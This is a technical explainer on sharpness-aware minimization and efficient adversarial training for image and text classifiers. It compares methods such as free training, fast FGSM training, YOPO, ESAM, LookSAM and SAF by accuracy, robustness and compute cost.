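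A negative cosine is a more useful warning. If a loss is convex, the slope along the ascent direction cannot decrease, so the two gradients always have a positive cosine. A negative cosine therefore means the step has ended where the loss is falling along the step's direction. When Kim and colleagues ran SAM on the Beale function, the cosine swung between −1 and 1 once the weights were stuck near the saddle.

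In neural networks, Liu and colleagues found that the cosine fell considerably as the radius ρ rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and that adding noise slowed the fall. Wu and colleagues tracked the ratio of one-step to 20-step sharpness over the course of training, but computing it requires many extra gradient passes. Park and colleagues monitor the change in loss during the ascent step and the ratio of the two gradient lengths, which take less computation. A drop in loss together with a very small ratio suggests a hallucinated minimizer.

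### Does SAM make a network robust to attack?

If perturbing the weights is similar to perturbing the inputs, SAM should provide some robustness without training on attacked images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* tested this on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack, limiting the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 32/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
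| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| PGD training, ε = 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| PGD training, ε = 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

The study highlights the increase from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from Adam, another common optimizer. SGD is probably the fairer baseline, and SAM more than doubled its robust accuracy while also improving clean accuracy. SAM also helped with text. In movie-review classification, a word-changing attack succeeded 17.1% of the time against a network trained with SAM, compared with 22.7% for standard training.

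The study suggests SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. But its image attack is very weak, with perturbations about a fourteenth as long as a full FGSM step at 8/255. Even so, PGD training at the smallest radius made the network about twice as robust as SAM did.

A simple model in the same study shows why SAM has a weaker effect. In this model, a linear classifier can use one feature that an attacker cannot reverse and many weak features that small changes can reverse. If the weak features have average strength a, adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by a/(a − ε). SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about 1 + 2ρ²/3. With a = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM with ρ = 0.05 increases it by less than 0.2%. By the same formula, SAM would need ρ ≈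 1.22 to double it, but the approximation is unreliable at that radius.

In deep networks, SAM also trains against a different kind of change from the one an attacker makes. In a linear layer W, changing one image x by δ has the same effect as changing the weights by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². But an attacker can choose a new δ for every image, while SAM normally uses one weight change per batch. FGSM training trains the network directly against input changes and takes no more compute than SAM. A radius as small as 1/255 should also be well below the point where FGSM training collapses, so SAM's main advantage over it is clean accuracy.

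## How can the cost of the extra gradient be cut?

Adversarial training can get the attack and the weight update from one backward pass, which removes the extra gradient. SAM cannot do this, because both of its gradients are with respect to the weights and the second depends on the first. SAM variants that need less computation compute the ascent step on less data, compute it less often, or replace it.

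### Free adversarial training

A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers. Once it reaches the first layer, computing the gradient with respect to the pixels as well takes only a little more work. Ordinary training skips this step. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes it, so that one backward pass gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient.

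The difficulty is that the input gradient arrives too late to perturb the images for the same update. Free adversarial training therefore uses each batch r times in a row:

1. Start with the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch, or with zero at the beginning of training.
2. Run one gradient pass on the perturbed images x + δ to get both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
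4. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to between −ε and ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been r passes on this batch, then go to the next one.

In the first pass on a batch, δ has been computed on other images and is probably little better than noise. The other r − 1 passes use a perturbation computed on the batch's own images, though with slightly older weights. With r = 1, the network would never train on a perturbation computed for the image it is added to.

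To keep the total computation fixed, the method divides the number of epochs by r. Here is what a budget of 80,000 gradient passes buys on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128:

| Training method | Batches | Ascent steps | Weight updates | Epochs of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SGD | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 205 |
| FGSM training | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 102 |
| Free training, r = 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 26 |
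| PGD-7 training | 10,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 26 |

Free training with r = 8 makes eight times as many weight updates as PGD-7 for the same computation, but it uses far fewer different batches than ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues measured the effect of replays alone by training without any attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly for small r and sharply for large r, but at r = 16 it was still above the 87.25% of a PGD-trained network.

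They then trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with the attack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, r = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, r = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| Free, r = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, r = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

Robustness stops improving at about r = 8, while clean accuracy keeps falling. At r = 8, free training is about as robust as PGD-7 and takes a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than PGD-7 on both clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and attacked ones (25.88% against 22.76%). Free training also trained a robust ImageNet classifier in two days on four GPUs, whereas earlier projects had used 53 or 128 GPUs.

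### What fast adversarial training changed

Wong and colleagues asked why free training resisted PGD attacks when FGSM training did not. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the previous perturbation instead of from zero. Doing the same in FGSM training, without replays, raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.37%. Starting from random noise raised it to 44.01%, so reusing the previous perturbation was not necessary.

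Fast adversarial training therefore drops the replays and uses FGSM with a random start. It also gives up the shared backward pass, so each weight update takes two gradient passes instead of one. In return, every update uses a new batch, and training needs fewer updates.

They also borrowed two techniques from a competition for fast ordinary training. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does part of the computation with 16-bit numbers. With both techniques, they measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10:

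| Training method | Epochs of data | Gradient passes per image | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |
| Free, r = 8 | 10 | 80 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |

Training time is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. On the same hardware, the original free recipe took 674 minutes and the original PGD-7 recipe took 4,966. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM cuts the time by a factor of only 2.8, so most of the reduction from days to minutes came from the shorter schedule, faster arithmetic and a smaller network, which also speed up PGD training.

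On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training with r = 4 took 52 hours. Both reached about 43% accuracy under PGD, but free training had higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%). Part of the time difference came from using smaller images early in fast training. Mixed precision alone cut free training to 39 hours, but adding the other techniques made its results worse.

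In the more recent *FastAT Benchmark*, free training reached 44.34 ± 0.17% accuracy under AutoAttack in 33 minutes. It was more consistent than FGSM with a random start, but N-FGSM was over 3 points more robust in about the same time. Free training is no longer the best choice for robustness, but researchers still use it. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to produce the adversarially trained networks in its study of attacks.

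### Attacking through the first layer

A perturbation of the image affects the rest of the network only through the first layer's output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, use this to make ascent steps cheaper. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

> ∇x L = (∂f₀/∂x)ᵀ p

where f₀ is the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p takes a full gradient pass, but the other factor involves only one layer. Their method, YOPO, computes p once, keeps it fixed for several ascent steps, and then computes it again.

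YOPO-5-3, for example, makes five full passes on each batch and takes three ascent steps for each value of p, giving 15 ascent steps for about as much computation as five. It sums the weight gradients from the full passes and updates the weights once at the end. Zhang and colleagues note that free training is essentially YOPO with one ascent step per pass, except that it updates the weights after every pass.

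The first-layer steps add less to the attack than one would expect from their number. If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so ∂f₀/∂x is the same everywhere. With p fixed, all three steps then go in the same direction and amount to one step three times as long, clipped at ε. *Fast Propagation is Better* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) also describes YOPO's attack as weak, because it gets part of its gradient information from the first layer alone.

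On CIFAR-10 with a larger WideResNet, the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 233 |
| PGD-10 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free, r = 8 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 47.98 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10. The method itself saved only about half of the computation per epoch, by making five full passes per batch instead of eleven. The rest of the speedup came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Together, these changes cut the passes per image from 1,155 to 200, a factor of 5.8. Like YOPO-5-3, YOPO-3-5 takes 15 ascent steps per batch, but with only three full passes it was 5 points less robust. Shafahi and colleagues later reached 48.03% robust accuracy using free training with r = 10 on the same type of network, so free training and YOPO are about equally effective.

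Jia and colleagues reduce the computation in both gradient passes by running them on part of the network. For each batch, they randomly skip some of the network's repeated blocks and use the remaining subnetwork for both the attack and the weight update. They use the full network after training. Training took 70% as long as FGSM with a random start and gave better robustness. They credit the regularizing effect of skipping blocks with preventing catastrophic overfitting.

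### Why SAM cannot share a backward pass

Free training gets two different gradients at the same point, with weights w and images x + δ. SAM needs the same kind of gradient at two different points:

> g = ∇L(w), and then ∇L(w + ρ g/‖g‖)

A backward pass gives gradients only for the weights it runs on, and the second set of weights is unknown until the first pass finishes. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) notes that the two passes therefore cannot run in parallel, which is a bottleneck in large-batch training.

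The version of SAM closest to free training would keep a weight perturbation v from one update to the next. A single gradient at w + v would update both the weights and v. This takes one pass per update, but at the start of each batch, v comes from the previous batch. Replaying batches would largely solve that problem, as it does in free training. However, replays lower accuracy on clean data, which SAM is meant to improve.

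Reusing gradients can be difficult even when the perturbation is in the input. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which uses perturbed images to improve ordinary image recognition, takes gradient reuse from free training and YOPO. Reuse initially made training unstable. The suspected cause was batch normalization, because the attack used long-run averages while training used the current batch's statistics. When both used the current batch's statistics, the network could exploit information that leaked between images through the normalization, and training accuracy became implausibly high. Shuffling the images between normalization groups prevented the leak.

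### Using part of the batch or the weights

The simplest way to make SAM cheaper is to compute its ascent step on fewer examples. Andrew Brock and colleagues tried this in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, with a random fifth S of each batch B:

> w ← w − η ∇L_B( w + ρ ∇L_S(w)/‖∇L_S(w)‖ )

This takes 1.2 gradient passes per update, and accuracy was as good as with the whole batch. In practice, training took 20% to 40% longer than without SAM, instead of 100% longer. For one of the largest networks, a training step went from 1.40 to 1.96 seconds, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.3%.

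ESAM (Efficient SAM), from Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sharpness-aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks*, reduces the work in both passes:

1. Choose each weight for perturbation with probability β. Shift the chosen weights by ρ/β times their gradient, and leave the others alone.
2. Run a forward pass at the shifted weights, and find how much each example's loss has risen.
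3. Keep the fraction γ of examples whose loss rose most, and update the original weights with the gradient on those examples.

Dividing by β makes the average perturbation equal to SAM's, but each perturbation is about 1/√β times as long, or 1.29 times at the usual β = 0.6. ESAM therefore also changes the effective radius.

Perturbing fewer weights saves little time, because the backward pass still has to go through the later layers to reach the earlier ones. In separate tests on CIFAR, this part of ESAM increased training speed by 8% to 11% over SAM. Using half of the examples in the second gradient increased it by 22% to 26%. Together they gave the following results:

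| Network and dataset | SGD accuracy (%) | SAM accuracy (%) | ESAM accuracy (%) | ESAM time relative to SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.17 | 80.17 | 80.41 | 1.44 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 84.51 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.00 | 76.70 | 77.05 | 1.57 |

The time savings are clearer than the accuracy gains over SAM. Du and colleagues report the best test accuracy from each CIFAR run, which inflates every method's results, and they took the ImageNet figures for SGD and SAM from another paper. They cite neither free nor fast adversarial training, so their work resembles those methods only in aiming to save gradient computation.

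*ZO-SAM* (2026), designed for networks in which most weights are zero, replaces one of SAM's two backward passes with a gradient estimate based on changes in the loss. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects whole layers, favoring those with large gradients, and perturbs and updates only the selected ones. This can save little time when the base method is already fast. When the method was added to a one-pass version of SAM for fine-tuning an image transformer, it used about two thirds of the layers but cut the time per epoch by only 4.4%. Accuracy fell by 0.06 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on CIFAR-100.

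### Can SAM reuse an old gradient?

Reusing a gradient from an earlier batch for the ascent step would avoid the extra gradient computation. But when Brock and colleagues computed the ascent step on a different batch from the update, SAM lost all its benefit. The same happened with three other networks in the later SAMPa experiments, described in the previous section.

If the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1) from the earlier example belong to two successive batches and ρ = 0.1, the second batch's own ascent step raises its loss by about 0.32. The first batch's ascent step changes that loss by 0.1 × (−9 + 1)/√10 ≈ −0.25, so using it for the second batch lowers the loss instead of raising it.

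LookSAM, the method proposed in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reuses old information in a different way. At every fifth update, it computes both the ordinary gradient g and the SAM gradient gₛ, and keeps the part of gₛ that is perpendicular to g:

> gᵥ = gₛ − (gₛ·g/‖g‖²) g

For the next four updates, it computes only the ordinary gradient g of the new batch and adds the stored part, rescaled to match:

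> w ← w − η ( g + α (‖g‖/‖gᵥ‖) gᵥ )

where α controls the strength of the correction. Five updates take six gradient passes, or 1.2 each. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 68.1% with AdamW, 68.9% with SAM and 68.8% with LookSAM. LookSAM ran at 83% of AdamW's speed, which is what 1.2 passes per update predicts, and SAM ran at 50%.

This result is compatible with Brock and colleagues' test because LookSAM computes g and gₛ on the same batch to measure the correction, and only then reuses it on other batches. The part of SAM's gradient perpendicular to g evidently changes slowly enough to remain useful for a few updates.

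*Momentum-SAM* (Becker, Altrock and Risse, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the test. It perturbs the weights along the momentum vector, a running sum of past gradients that most optimizers already store, so it needs only one gradient pass per update and almost no extra memory. Becker et al. credit the idea to Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which also computes its gradient at a point shifted along the momentum, and not to adversarial training. They report that Momentum-SAM reaches low sharpness. But the momentum vector combines many batches, so it should be closer to the full training-set gradient than to the current batch's gradient, and SAM does poorly when its ascent step uses the full training-set gradient.

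*EMASAM* (2026) keeps a running average w̄ of the weights and shifts the current weights further away from it, in the direction w − w̄. This perturbation doesn't depend on the current batch's gradient, so each update needs only one backward pass. The paper also presents this independence as an advantage because it avoids gradient noise, and reports higher test accuracy than the methods it compares against.

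This shift doesn't obviously raise the loss. With plain SGD, w − w̄ is a weighted sum of recent updates, so it points roughly where the weights were already heading, which is usually downhill. It would point uphill mainly when the weights are oscillating across a narrow valley and the last step overshot the bottom. If *EMASAM*'s gains hold up, they probably come from something other than approximating SAM's ascent step. Brock and colleagues' test shows that the gradient of one other batch is a bad substitute, but it doesn't rule out every perturbation that ignores the current batch. Even random perturbations gave part of SAM's gain in Tiwary and Aananth's experiments.

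Single-step SAM (S²-SAM) also uses one pass per update. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* describes it as approximating the gradient at the shifted weights with a Taylor expansion around the current ones. Its first correction is ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. Computing this term exactly takes about as much work as a second gradient, so a one-pass method has to estimate it with less computation, for example from earlier gradients.

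### Running the two gradients in parallel

SAMPa avoids the wait between the two gradients by predicting where the weights will be after the next update. It stores a gradient h of the current batch, computed at the predicted weights, and repeats these steps:

1. Shift the weights to w + ρ h/‖h‖, and predict the next weights as y = w − ηh.
2. On one device, compute the current batch's gradient at the shifted weights. At the same time, on another device, compute the next batch's gradient at y.
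3. Update w with the first of these gradients, and store the second as the new h.

SAMPa still computes both the ascent gradient and the update gradient for each update on the same batch, so it avoids the problem in Brock and colleagues' test. Its ascent gradient is slightly inaccurate only because the prediction y differs from the actual new weights.

SAMPa still needs two gradient passes per update, but two devices with fast communication can run them in parallel, so an update can take about as long as one pass. Splitting each batch between the two devices would also roughly halve SAM's time, without any approximation, so SAMPa is most useful when the batch is too small to split efficiently.

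### Using SAM for only some updates

Another option is to use SAM only where it seems likely to help:

> if the loss looks sharp: w ← w − η ∇L_B( w + ρ g/‖g‖ )
>
> otherwise: w ← w − ηg

If a fraction q of the updates use SAM and the rest use the ordinary gradient, the average is 1 + q gradient passes per update. Ordinary and SAM updates both need g, so testing for sharpness by the length of g takes almost no extra computation. AE-SAM uses such a test to decide when to apply SAM. According to *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025), AE-SAM is based on the premise that SAM's update is more useful in sharp regions than in flat ones. That paper's own method, ARSAM, combines this idea with LookSAM's by varying how often it computes the SAM gradient and reusing part of it in between.

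A fixed schedule is simpler. Park and colleagues use SGD for the first 10% of training as a remedy for hallucinated minimizers, which also reduces the average to 1.9 passes per step. This did not lower accuracy at the best radius, so SAM isn't needed at the beginning of training.

The theory is less clear about how much later SAM could start. Wen and colleagues' analysis suggests that the last part of training matters most, but Luo and colleagues' variance penalty acts earlier. If most of SAM's benefit comes from that penalty, starting SAM only near the end would lose it.

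### Replacing the ascent step with a trajectory loss

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free*, remove the ascent step and try to measure sharpness from the path the weights take during ordinary training. An SGD update with learning rate η lowers the loss on its batch by about η‖∇L‖², and SAM's sharpness is about ρ‖∇L‖. Both grow with the gradient norm, so a sudden drop in the loss is a sign of sharpness, and penalizing such drops should favor flatter regions.

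Successive batches contain different images, so their method, SAF, compares the network's outputs on the same image three epochs apart. It minimizes

> L_B(w) + λ × the average over the batch of KL( old output/τ, current output/τ )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Dividing the outputs by τ = 5 makes the probabilities less extreme, λ is 0.3, and the penalty begins after epoch 5 because earlier outputs are unreliable. Each update takes one gradient pass.

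The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Images per second | Speed relative to SGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 76.0 | 1,627 | 100 |
| SAM | 76.9 | 802 | 49 |
| ESAM | 77.1 | 1,037 | 64 |
| MESA | 77.5 | 1,386 | 85 |
| SAF | 77.8 | 1,612 | 99 |

SAF had the highest accuracy at almost the same speed as SGD. The ESAM figures come from the ESAM paper, so the comparison with ESAM is less reliable than the others. On CIFAR-100, SAF was about as accurate as SAM for a ResNet-18 (80.06% against 80.18%) and slightly more accurate for a WideResNet (83.81% against 83.51%).

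SAF gains speed by using more memory. Storing 1,000 outputs for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images over three epochs, at four bytes per number, takes about 15 gigabytes. The same calculation gives 60 megabytes for CIFAR-100. MESA, the memory-efficient version, computes the comparison outputs from a running average of the weights instead of storing them. It needs only 98 megabytes on ImageNet but makes training about 15% slower.

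It is doubtful that SAF works by reducing sharpness in the way its derivation suggests. Subtracting the current loss from an old one and penalizing the difference would partly cancel the ordinary training loss, so Du and colleagues use the KL divergence instead. Distillation uses the same kind of penalty to train a network to match another network's outputs, and it can improve accuracy by itself. SAF did lower SAM's measure of sharpness as soon as the penalty began. But in the second half of training, the networks trained with SAM were flatter by that measure, even though SAF was more accurate on ImageNet.

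"Sharpness-Aware Training for Free" doesn't cite Shafahi and colleagues' "Adversarial Training for Free!" despite the similar title. Both methods avoid the extra gradient, but free adversarial training still computes an ascent step, using the gradient from a backward pass it needs anyway, while SAF has no ascent step.
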